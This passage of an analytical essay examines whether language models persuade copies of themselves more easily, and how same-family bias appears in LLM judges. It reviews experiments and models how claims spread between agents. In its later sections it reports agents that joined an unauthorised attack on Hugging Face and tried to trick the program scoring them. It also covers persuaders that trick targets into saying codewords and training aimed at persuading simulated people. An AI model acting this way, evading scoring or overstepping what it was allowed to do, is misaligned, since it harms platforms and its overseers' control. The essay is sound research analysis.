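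Bozdag and colleagues found larger differences between persuaders. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o were about 30% more effective than Claude 3 Haiku. Llama 3.3 70B was also the easiest target to persuade with a single message, so the cell where it argues to itself should be high even without a same-model advantage. If persuader strength and target susceptibility multiply, that cell would also show a false advantage after adjustment. OpenAI's o4-mini, one of the models they added later, was both the strongest persuader and the most resistant target. Its score when arguing to itself would look high compared with other persuaders' scores on o4-mini, but low compared with its own scores on other targets.

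### A persuader that shares the target's opinion

Bozdag and colleagues also asked each persuader whether it agreed with the claim it was defending. Most models were more persuasive when they agreed. This could affect the diagonal, where the persuader and target are the same model, in a way that averaging would not remove.

If GPT-4o opposes a claim, a copy of GPT-4o will usually oppose it too, because four of the five models gave stable ratings when the researchers asked them repeatedly. A copy trying to persuade GPT-4o must then argue against its own opinion, which tends to make it less persuasive. A different model may believe the claim and argue for it more effectively. In one of the published conversations, Llama 3.3 70B moved GPT-4o from opposing to supporting the claim that police forces should not have to make all officers wear body cameras.

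The diagonal would then be too low on the questions where the target's opinion could change most, and the experiment could miss a real same-model advantage. Shared knowledge would raise the diagonal. An experimenter could separate the two effects by recording each persuader's own opinion of a claim and comparing only persuaders that hold the same opinion.

Persuasion is harder to measure in long conversations because the persuader sometimes retreats to a weaker claim, and the target then reports its support for that claim instead of the original. For example, Claude 3 Haiku had to defend the claim that a watched pot never boils, but ended up arguing that watching a pot makes the wait feel longer. Llama 3.3 70B reported complete support, then completely opposed the original claim when shown it again.

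The final question does not always correct this. In one conversation, two copies of Llama 3.3 70B discussed the claim that watermelon seeds grow in a person's stomach. The target finally reported complete support, but in its message it only called the claim a useful teaching tool when presented as a joke. GPT-4o, as an outside judge, rated that message as neutral.

Bozdag and colleagues checked the ratings by also having each target choose among written options. On false claims, the choice and the rating agreed in direction 98.3% of the time for GPT-4o-mini but only 69.1% of the time for Llama 3.3 70B. If they disagree more often when the persuader and target are the same model, the same-model cells will overstate belief shift.

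### The same arguments in front of every judge

In a conversation, the persuader replies to what the target says, so two targets never receive quite the same arguments. Suttle and Lillis avoid this by having each of their 20 judge configurations read the same randomly drawn pairs of arguments. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro serve as both advocates and judges, while GPT-4o serves only as an advocate.

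Their score, however, has no direction. For two advocates that won *m*₁ and *m*₂ of *n* trials, it is

$$p_2 = \frac{|m_1 - m_2|}{2n}$$

A judge scores 0.2 whether its own model won or lost 70 of 100 trials. The score therefore measures how much the choice of advocate matters, but not whether the judge favours its own model.

One pairing still permits a rough comparison. The largest gap was usually between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o, the weakest advocate. If each judge's largest score comes from that pairing, adding 50% to it gives GPT-5.1's winning rate. These are the rates when the advocates saw only the facts and the legal question:

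| Judge | GPT-5.1's winning rate against GPT-4o, more reasoning | Less reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 66% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 87% | 90% |

GPT-5.1 favoured arguments written by GPT-5.1 no more than Claude did, and less than DeepSeek did. This counts against a large same-model advantage for GPT-5.1, but only in this pairing. Each rate comes from roughly 100 trials, and the losing advocate was another OpenAI model. Suttle and Lillis have published their data, so the same comparison is possible for the pairings among GPT-5.1, Claude and Gemini, where each judge would compare arguments from its own model with arguments from a rival model.

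The analysis of argument features suggests how a diagonal effect could arise without judges recognising authorship. Claude's arguments made the most separate points, 4.3 on average, and Gemini's made the fewest, 3.5. When one side made more points, Gemini 3 Pro sided with it only 43% to 45% of the time, whereas regressions for the two Claude Sonnet configurations showed a preference for more points. Each judge therefore tended to favour arguments with about as many points as its own model makes.

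Any persuader that wrote like Gemini would benefit from Gemini's preference. But Gemini could instead favour its own arguments for some other reason, with the number of points only indicating which arguments are its own. The counts are also unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced them, and two human annotators who tried the same task on 50 arguments agreed on the number for only one.

The one-sided legal trial does measure belief shift, but GPT-5.1 wrote every argument in it, so it fills only one row of a matrix.

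### Correcting for quality in a panel of judges

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) works out a similar correction for judges that choose between answers. A judge from each of four open model families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compared every pair of families' answers to 194 prompts, in both orders, for 9,312 verdicts. No judge compared answers it had written itself, so the study measures judges' preference for their own family, not for their own text.

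A family's support from a judge is the average share of comparisons it wins, with half a point for ties and for pairs where the order changed the verdict. The uncorrected measure compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the other three. As in the invented matrix, this mixes up preference and quality, since a strong family should get more support from every judge. The corrected measure keeps the answers the same and changes the judge:

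$$\text{Lift}_f = P(f,f) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j \neq f} P(j,f)$$

The first letter is the judge's family and the second is the family of the model that wrote the answer. The table's uncorrected figures for Gemma and Llama follow from the published support.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 16.0 pp | 7.6 pp |
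| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 5.7 pp | 8.4 pp |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 5.6 pp | 3.4 pp |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | −0.4 pp | 7.6 pp |

Without the correction, Qwen seems strongly biased and Yi seems neutral, but their corrected lifts are equal. The uncorrected measure closely tracked the families' overall strength (r = 0.95). All four corrected lifts are statistically significant and average 6.7 pp.

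Judges gave their own family 55.1% on average, about 5 points above an even share. The choices were zero-sum, so judges who favoured their own family gave less support to the others, which raised the lift to 6.7 points.

This correction does not carry over directly to persuasion. Judges that must pick a winner all give out the same total support. Targets have no such limit, and some change their answer far more often than others. Applied along the rows of the first invented matrix, Awuni and colleagues' formula gives 13, −2 and 4 pp instead of 5. A persuasion experiment has to correct for how readily each target changes its answer as well as how strong each persuader is.

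Awuni and colleagues tested whether quality could explain the remaining lift. Adding controls for answer strength, style and length raised the family coefficient in their regression only from 0.270 to 0.301. On 248 pairs with human verdicts, adding those verdicts raised it from 0.370 to 0.382. This is useful evidence but doesn't prove equal quality, because the two annotators agreed on only about two-thirds of the 400 pairs they judged.

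Predictability accounted for more of the family effect. The judge assigned the typical token in a same-family answer a probability of about 50%, compared with about 25% in another family's answer. Adding this difference to the regression cut the family coefficient by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, but it remained significant. Awuni and colleagues do not treat this as proof of cause, since something else might make text both easier to predict and better in the judge's view. The result still fits the explanation Wataoka and colleagues proposed for self-preference.

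The size of the lift is less certain than its direction. Reversing the order of the answers changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs overall and in 78.8% of the pairs Gemma judged. Those pairs count as even splits, so they add nothing to the lift. Among pairs with a stable winner, the lift was 21.1 pp, but this is a selected group that includes many more of Qwen's verdicts than Gemma's. Removing the Qwen judge lowered the lift to 3.7 pp. All four model families date from 2024, and the study did not test closed models or tasks with an answer key.

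### A family test that found nothing

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, found no preference among judges for answers from their own model family. They ran this test as a check in a larger study of whether judges agree with people. In one dataset, three models answered health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, and judges scored each answer for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. Two of the three answering models, Sarvam-M and Qwen3, also served as judges.

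Their method works on the three answers to one question:

1. Measure how far the judge's score for an answer lies above or below its own average for the three answers, in standard deviations (SD). This removes how generous the judge is and how hard the question is.
2. Subtract the same figure for the human scores, to remove quality as people see it.
3. Subtract the corresponding figure for the other judges, to remove whatever models in general like about the answer.

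Suppose a Qwen judge scores Qwen's answer 0.50 SD above its average, and people score it 0.20 SD above theirs, a difference of 0.30. If the other judges score it 0.45 SD above their average, they differ from people by 0.25, so the family effect is 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05 SD. The human score cancels when it is subtracted from both sides in this way, so the test compares one family's judges with the rest on the same answer, as Awuni and colleagues' test does.

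No family's effect was larger than 0.035 SD in either direction, and none was close to significant (p ≥ 0.58). For a rough comparison, if a judge's impressions of two answers vary independently with the same spread, its own family's answer would need an advantage of about 0.18 SD to be chosen 55.1% of the time, roughly five times the largest effect here.

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain this. Awuni and colleagues' judges had to choose between two answers in English, while these judges scored answers one at a time in three Indian languages. A forced choice can reveal a small preference that does not show up in a coarse score. The health scores were also noisy, with an average correlation of 0.18 between two judges and 0.09 between a judge and the human reference, so a high p-value does not rule out a modest effect. The model families differ as well, and a preference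 in Gemma may not appear in Sarvam-M.

Mukherjee and colleagues found another reason not to treat model family as a measure of similarity. They compared the scoring patterns of the 14 judges they had not trained further on this dataset. Each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies, and the only pair from one family, two Qwen3 models, ranked fourth. In a persuasion matrix, some models outside the target's family may therefore have preferences closer to the target's than models within its family do. Using only those outside models for comparison would make the same-model advantage look smaller.

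### Filling the matrix with fixed arguments

Suttle and Lillis already have most of the materials for a direct test, including the arguments and a one-sided trial that can measure changed answers. Each judge could read the arguments by all four advocates, one at a time and always against its earlier decision. This would fill four rows of the persuader-by-target table instead of one. Three of the advocates would also be targets, and every target that had reached the same decision could read the same texts.

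Applied to GPT-5.1 and Claude, the formula given earlier would start with how much more often GPT-5.1 changed its answer after reading its own arguments than after reading Claude's. It would then subtract the difference between the same two sets of arguments, in the same order, with Claude as the target, and halve the result. Results from Gemini, DeepSeek and the other judges could be used to compare how persuasive the two writers are to targets that wrote neither set of arguments. The targets would have to be compared on cases where they had first reached the same decision, because each reads only arguments for the side it rejected.

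Crossing the models also avoids scoring the quality of each argument, which models do badly. Bozdag and colleagues gave three models pairs of arguments that people had rated for persuasiveness and asked which was more persuasive. GPT-4o was right 54.6% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 51.6% and Llama 3 70B 49.3%, where guessing would give 50%. Matching arguments on such scores would leave large differences in quality between persuaders. Crossing the models instead measures each persuader's strength from how the targets respond.

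The main limit of the existing material is that it covers only 15 cases. Each advocate's 20 arguments per case repeat many of the same points, so more arguments on the same cases would add little. New cases would also let the experimenter record each advocate's own verdict before it writes. This is needed because GPT-5.1 will often have to argue against its own verdict to change another GPT-5.1's, and the comparison with Claude is fair only on cases where Claude also has to argue against its own verdict.

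## How much a same-model advantage would change influence between agents

A full persuasion matrix would give the same-model advantage as a difference in changed answers, perhaps 3 or 5 percentage points. Even that small a gap could matter, because an agent that adopts a claim may go on to argue for it to other agents. Larger influences, such as which model is reading, could also obscure it. Nobody has published an adjusted estimate of the advantage from a matrix that measures belief shift, so the sizes used for it here are invented, while the figures for other influences come from experiments.

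### Votes, scores and changed answers

The effects measured so far are in different units. Qwen2.5-72B's vote for its own wrong answers on MMLU was 19.3 percentage points higher than its vote for other models' wrong answers. Judges scored lists of story constraints 0.43 points higher on a 7-point scale when the lists were labeled as the judges' own. When three models were told that they were talking to another LLM, the share of answers they changed rose by 1.2 percentage points.

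These numbers cannot be ranked by size because a vote records only which argument scored higher. A judge that scores one argument 5.0 and the other 4.9 votes for the first every time, and so does a judge that scores them 6 and 3.

The size of a shift in belief doesn't determine how many answers change either. Suppose an argument from the target's own model always raises the target's probability for the argued answer by 6 points more than another model's argument does. The extra 6 points change the answer only when they move that probability past 50%. If the other model's argument would have left it between 44% and 50% on one question in ten, the advantage is 10 percentage points of changed answers. If that never happens, the advantage is zero. To convert between these units, an experimenter would have to collect votes, scores, and answers before and after reading, all from the same target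 on the same arguments.

Persuasion tests can disagree about which models are most persuasive. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran fifteen models through nine published tests. One test counts the dollars that a simulated target donates, another tracks its stated intention to eat less meat, and another records how often the persuader tricks it into saying a codeword. Because the tests share no common unit, the researchers could compare only their rankings of the models. The rank correlation between tests averaged 0.25 across the eight that gave reliable scores, and seven different models came first on at least one test. Some of the disagreement arose because certain models refuse manipulative tasks, and refusals scored zero. The size of a same-model advantage on one task may therefore be a poor guide to its size on another,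 even if both use the same unit.

### A simple model of spread

Of the three units, only the changed answer shows directly how a claim might spread. Suppose that *k* other agents read each agent that adopts a claim, and that each reader adopts it with probability *p*. One adopter then produces *kp* new adopters on average, and those produce (*kp*)² more. If *kp* is below 1, the expected total, counting the first adopter, is

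$$1 + kp + (kp)^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-kp}$$

The table uses invented values of *p*, with five readers for each adopter. The second row in each pair adds a same-model advantage of 3 percentage points.

| Chance that a reader adopts (*p*) | New adopters per adopter (*kp*) | Expected total | Expected total after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 8% | 0.40 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 18% | 0.90 | 10 | 6.9 |
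| 21% | 1.05 | No limit | 14.2 |

Moving from 5% to 8% adds one adopter for every three claims that someone starts. Moving from 18% to 21% takes *kp* past 1, so each adopter persuades more than one other agent on average and a claim can keep spreading. Even at 21%, about 88% of claims would die out early by chance. The other 12% would keep spreading, though in a real system they would eventually run out of agents that had not heard them.

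The critical value of *p* is 1/*k*, so it falls as the audience grows, from 20% with five readers to 5% with twenty. On a message board that many agents read, an advantage of 3 points could therefore determine whether a claim that few readers accept keeps spreading.

The advantage applies only when the reader is a copy of the writer. Suppose copies make up a fraction *s* of every agent's readers, and *p* is 18% for other readers and 21% for copies. Then *kp* is 0.9 + 0.15*s*, which exceeds 1 only if copies make up more than two-thirds of the readers. It also matters whether agents argue in their own words. If an agent forwards a message unchanged, any advantage from actual authorship applies only to readers that are copies of its original author.

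The model makes the strong assumptions that every adopter reaches *k* agents that have not heard the claim, that each of them reads it once and decides independently, and that no agent argues against the claim or gives it up later. It also uses one value of *p* for every claim and every agent.

### Copies that agree and claims that repeat

Copies of one model tend to react alike, so they can't be assumed to decide independently. Five copies that read the same message may behave more like one reader whose decision counts five times. The expected number of new adopters stays the same, but the results become more extreme, with no adopters most of the time and five occasionally.

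Copies also tend to agree on which claims are credible. Suppose *p* is 36% for half of all claims and zero for the rest, so it averages 18%. The average *kp* is then 0.9, which suggests that claims die out, but *kp* is 1.8 for the credible half, and those claims spread. Averaging over many questions can therefore hide the claims that a same-model advantage, or a shared error, would affect most.

The model also fails when exposure is repeated. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (Banerjee and Moghaddas, 2026) measured how an agent's chance of adopting a claim depends on the number of peers that already accept it. The agents ran on Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, and the researchers repeated the work on Mistral-7B. Each prompt contained a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston and the number of the agent's ten peers that had accepted it,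 and the agent had to adopt or decline the forecast.

The chance of adoption followed an S-shaped curve, staying near zero with few endorsements, rising steeply around a threshold, and levelling off near certainty. A plausible forecast had an even chance of adoption with three endorsements from expert peers or 9.4 (interpolated) from unreliable ones. The simple model has no such threshold, because it counts each reader's decision once and ignores how many peers have already agreed. The curve means that a same-model advantage can't be a constant number of points. It can change the chance of adoption most near the threshold, and very little where adoption is nearly impossible or nearly certain.

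Banerjee and Moghaddas then placed 30 agents in networks and let each one respond to the share of its neighbours that believed the claim. In clustered networks, where an agent's neighbours are often neighbours of one another, 67% of agents on average ended up believing the claim, compared with 43% in mostly random networks with the same number of links. The simple model would predict wider spread in the random networks, because agents in clusters send more messages to neighbours that already believe the claim.

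A further test added agents that never gave up the belief, increased their share until the others agreed, and then removed that pressure. The whole group kept the belief. If this holds for stronger models, a small same-model advantage could have a lasting effect when it pushes a claim past the threshold, because the claim would stay adopted without it. The experiment can't show whether such an advantage exists, because every agent in a run used the same model and saw a count of peers rather than an argument.

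### Which model is reading

Which model is being persuaded matters much more than any same-model advantage considered here. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tested six models on 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general facts, medicine and hate speech. GPT-4o wrote messages supporting the wrong answer. After each of up to four messages, the researchers asked the question again in a separate prompt and left that exchange out of the conversation.

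Their robustness score is 100% minus the share of questions on which the model switched from the right answer to the wrong one. The table averages it over the three subjects. The last column comes from runs in which a note presented the message as coming from "one of us", which is the closest the study came to a same-group label.

| Target | Robustness | With the "one of us" note |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.7% | 74.0% |
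| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3% | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 32.5% | 29.0% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 21.7% | 18.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 19.7% | 38.5% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 3.5% | 4.1% |

The gap between the most and least resistant models is 68 percentage points. Llama 3.2-3B was persuaded so easily that 82.5% of its changes came after the first persuasive message, so the message's author could make almost no difference. Robustness also varied greatly by subject. GPT-4o-mini's was 84.0% on general facts and 42.9% on medicine.

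The note made the two Qwen models and Llama 3.3-70B easier to persuade, by 3.5 to 5.0 points, and the other three models harder to persuade, including Mistral 7B by almost 19 points. An in-group label can have an effect of the size that a same-model test would need to detect, but in either direction. The note did not identify the group as copies of the reader, so this was a test of a weaker idea than same-model authorship.

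GPT-4o-mini's resistance to GPT-4o's arguments may not be evidence against an advantage within a model family. Huang and colleagues kept only questions that GPT-4o had answered with at least 95% confidence, and GPT-4o-mini may have been unusually confident in the same answers. The six models are also old, and current ones may be harder to persuade.

An instruction in the prompt can override most of these differences. In Banerjee and Moghaddas's test, agents with a "credulous" persona adopted both plausible and implausible forecasts after one endorsement, while "hardened" agents never adopted either. The tactic of an argument usually has a smaller effect. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) tested five tactics, such as citing authorities or creating urgency, on agents that had first stated a view on a controversial topic. They counted how often the agents changed sides and kept the new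 view after eight unrelated exchanges. The tactics raised this rate from 51.5% to between 63.3% and 69.4% for GPT-4.1-nano, but lowered it by 6 to 21 points for Llama 3.1 8B.

### Persuaders trained to persuade

Training a persuader also has a large effect. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to persuade a simulated person played by Qwen3-14B. The 120 test scenarios covered areas such as healthcare and financial advice, and each gave the simulated person a hidden reason for resisting, such as a threat to their identity or a dislike of being pressured.

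It is hard to tell which message helped from a reward based only on the final decision. So after each turn, Liu and colleagues asked a copy of the target three yes-or-no questions, including whether it was more open to the proposal than before, and read its answers as probabilities. The persuader earned a reward when these probabilities rose, but never saw the questions or answers.

The trained model won full acceptance in 52.5% of scenarios within ten turns, compared with 35.8% for the best version trained without the extra questions and 25.8% for the best of five untrained models. One of the five was Qwen3-14B, the same model as the target, so it won at most 25.8%, about half the rate of the smaller trained model. Being a copy of the target didn't make up for the lack of training, but these results don't measure the same-model advantage, since Qwen3-14B may be a weak persuader that gains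 a lot when persuading itself.

The targets followed rules about how to resist and when to accept, so acceptance in these scenarios is not belief shift as defined at the start. A persuader trained against Qwen3-14B may also have learned that model's habits, although Liu and colleagues report that its skill carried over to target models it had not trained against. If training can teach a different model what persuades a particular target, that model could gain the kind of advantage that a copy of the target might have naturally.

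### Many small exposures

Agents in a network read many messages, so even a tiny effect per message can add up. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles and Salesforce measured this in *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026). They placed 18 to 42 agents in each of five networks copied from real Twitter connections and had them discuss one of 55 policy statements for ten rounds. One agent argued for the statement, and in half of the 4,400 runs a second agent argued against it. After every round, each of the other agents answered a seven-option question about the statement, and the researchers converted the probabilities the agent gave the options into a belief score between 0 and 1.

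When two persuaders competed, each extra message that an agent read directly from the supporter was associated with a rise in belief of 0.0025 to 0.0055, depending on the model, and each extra message from the opponent with a fall of 0.0037 to 0.0069. Agents read about 50 messages from each side. The researchers estimate that the total association over a run was 0.16 to 0.26 for the supporter and 0.22 to 0.32 for the opponent, up to a third of the scale.

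Messages relayed by other agents had weaker associations, which added up to a fall of 0.015 to 0.053 for the opponent's position. These estimates come from a regression, and the messages were not randomly assigned.

If a copy's messages were 20% more effective than another model's, a total shift of 0.20 would become 0.24. Repeated messages would increase both the argument's effect and the same-model gain, but the gain would stay at 20% of the argument's effect. Repetition would make the advantage relatively more important only if the extra 0.04 changed a decision, for example by crossing a threshold or changing the result of a vote.

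The linear estimate fails when only one agent tries to persuade the others. In the four sparser networks, 69% to 83% of agents moved at least 0.10 towards the persuader. But the association per message was near zero and changed sign between models, so the amount of exposure evidently didn't explain which agents moved.

With two persuaders, average beliefs ended close to the view the model gave without any conversation. The beliefs all the copies already held therefore seem to have mattered more than who argued with them. All agents in a run used the same model, so authorship never varied. Initial beliefs also depended on an agent's position in the network, so the effects of initial beliefs and position are hard to separate.

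METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Several models were running, and many agents with different tasks shared the aim of tricking the program that scored them, so the record is not enough to tell whether any agent joined because a copy of itself had written the message.

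### Does persuasion carry into the next task?

A changed answer might also affect work unrelated to the argument. Jeong and colleagues had GPT-4.1-nano agents read either a persuasive argument or a neutral text, commit to a stance, and then do an unrelated coding or web-research task. They report that, compared with the neutral text, persuasion made web research take 56% longer and cover 16.3% more websites. The runs with no added text change how these figures should be interpreted.

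| Measure | No added text | Neutral text | Persuasive text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research, time | 83.1 s | 61.5 s | 95.9 s |
| Web research, websites | 2.47 | 2.08 | 2.42 |
| Coding, time | 21.4 s | 51.0 s | 25.2 s |

On two of the three measures, agents that read the persuasive text behaved much like agents that read nothing, while agents that read the neutral text behaved differently. Much of the reported effect may therefore come from something in the neutral conversation. Jeong and colleagues also found more web activity after the persuasive text whether or not it had changed the agent's stance. Across personas and tactics, more persuadable agents did not reliably show larger changes in later behaviour.

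A separate experiment put a belief or a disbelief directly into the prompt before the task, without any persuasion, and ran each version 250 times. Agents given the belief made 3.2 searches on average, compared with 4.4 for agents given the disbelief. A stated position can therefore affect later work, but the experiment did not measure how much an argument adds. There is no basis yet for assuming that a same-model argument that changes 3% more answers will also change 3% more of the agent's later actions.

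### How many trials a test needs

The smaller the advantage, the more trials it takes to detect. For two groups of independent trials with rates near 50%, the number needed in each group is roughly

$$n = \frac{2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.25}{d^2}$$

where *d* is the true gap. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% limit on false alarms, the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap (80% power), and 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome at 50%. For rates further from 50%, the variance is smaller.

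| Rates to tell apart | Gap | Trials per group |
|---|---|---|
| Near 50% | 13 pp | About 230 |
| Near 50% | 5 pp | About 1,570 |
| Near 50% | 3 pp | About 4,360 |
| 18% and 21% | 3 pp | About 2,730 |
| 5% and 8% | 3 pp | About 1,060 |

With 120 scenarios per persuader, as Liu and colleagues used, an unpaired comparison near 50% could reliably detect only gaps of about 18 points or more. That is enough to detect the effect of training, but not the much smaller advantages discussed here.

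Paired designs need fewer trials. For each question, the same target reads the same-model argument and the other model's argument in separate sessions, and the experimenter analyzes the questions where the outcomes differ. If they differ on 20% of questions, detecting a 5-point gap takes about 630 questions, compared with 1,570 per group in an unpaired design. If the two outcomes are unrelated, they differ on about half the questions, and pairing doesn't reduce the number of questions needed.

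The crossed comparison of two models from the previous section needs about 785 trials in each of its four cells, or about 3,140 in all, to detect an average advantage of 5 points. A simple comparison of two groups needs the same total, but the crossed comparison also controls for how persuasive each model is in general.

In a persuasion experiment, the number of distinct questions matters more than the number of runs. Suppose each group has 1,570 trials, made up of 15 questions run about 105 times each, with different questions in each group. If trials on the same question have a correlation of 0.1, each group contains as much information as about 138 independent trials, and the smallest gap the test could reliably detect is about 17 points.

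### Is a few points negligible?

A 3-point gain in persuasiveness for copies of the same model looks like a minor concern for a developer who wants agents to be harder to mislead. Choosing a different target model or changing a persona instruction can have an effect ten times as large. In a network that runs a single model, the advantage also applies to every message from an agent in the network, so it helps those agents' corrections as much as their errors.

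One reason to take the same-model advantage seriously is that a correction from a human or a different model would not get the extra 3 points. In the invented example, a mistaken claim passed between copies would spread at 21%, while an outside correction of equal quality would reach only 18% and probably die out. Differences in susceptibility don't create this asymmetry, because an easily persuaded target is easily persuaded by copies and outsiders alike.

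Averaging the opinions of more copies of a model would not reduce a same-model advantage. If 100 agents made independent errors, the random error in their average opinion would be a tenth of one agent's, but a bias that every copy shared would stay the same size.

The advantage should therefore matter most in systems where nearly all readers are copies of the same model, claims are close to the threshold for spreading, and corrections come from outside. In a small team of different models that read each other once, an advantage of a few points would be hard to notice. No published data show where real agent systems fall between these extremes, because that would require estimates of both *k* and *p* for the messages their agents exchange.

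The choice of remedy depends on whether copies persuade one another through familiar wording or through shared beliefs, although the spread itself does not. Rewording the messages addresses only the wording, so shared errors call for agents that run on different models.
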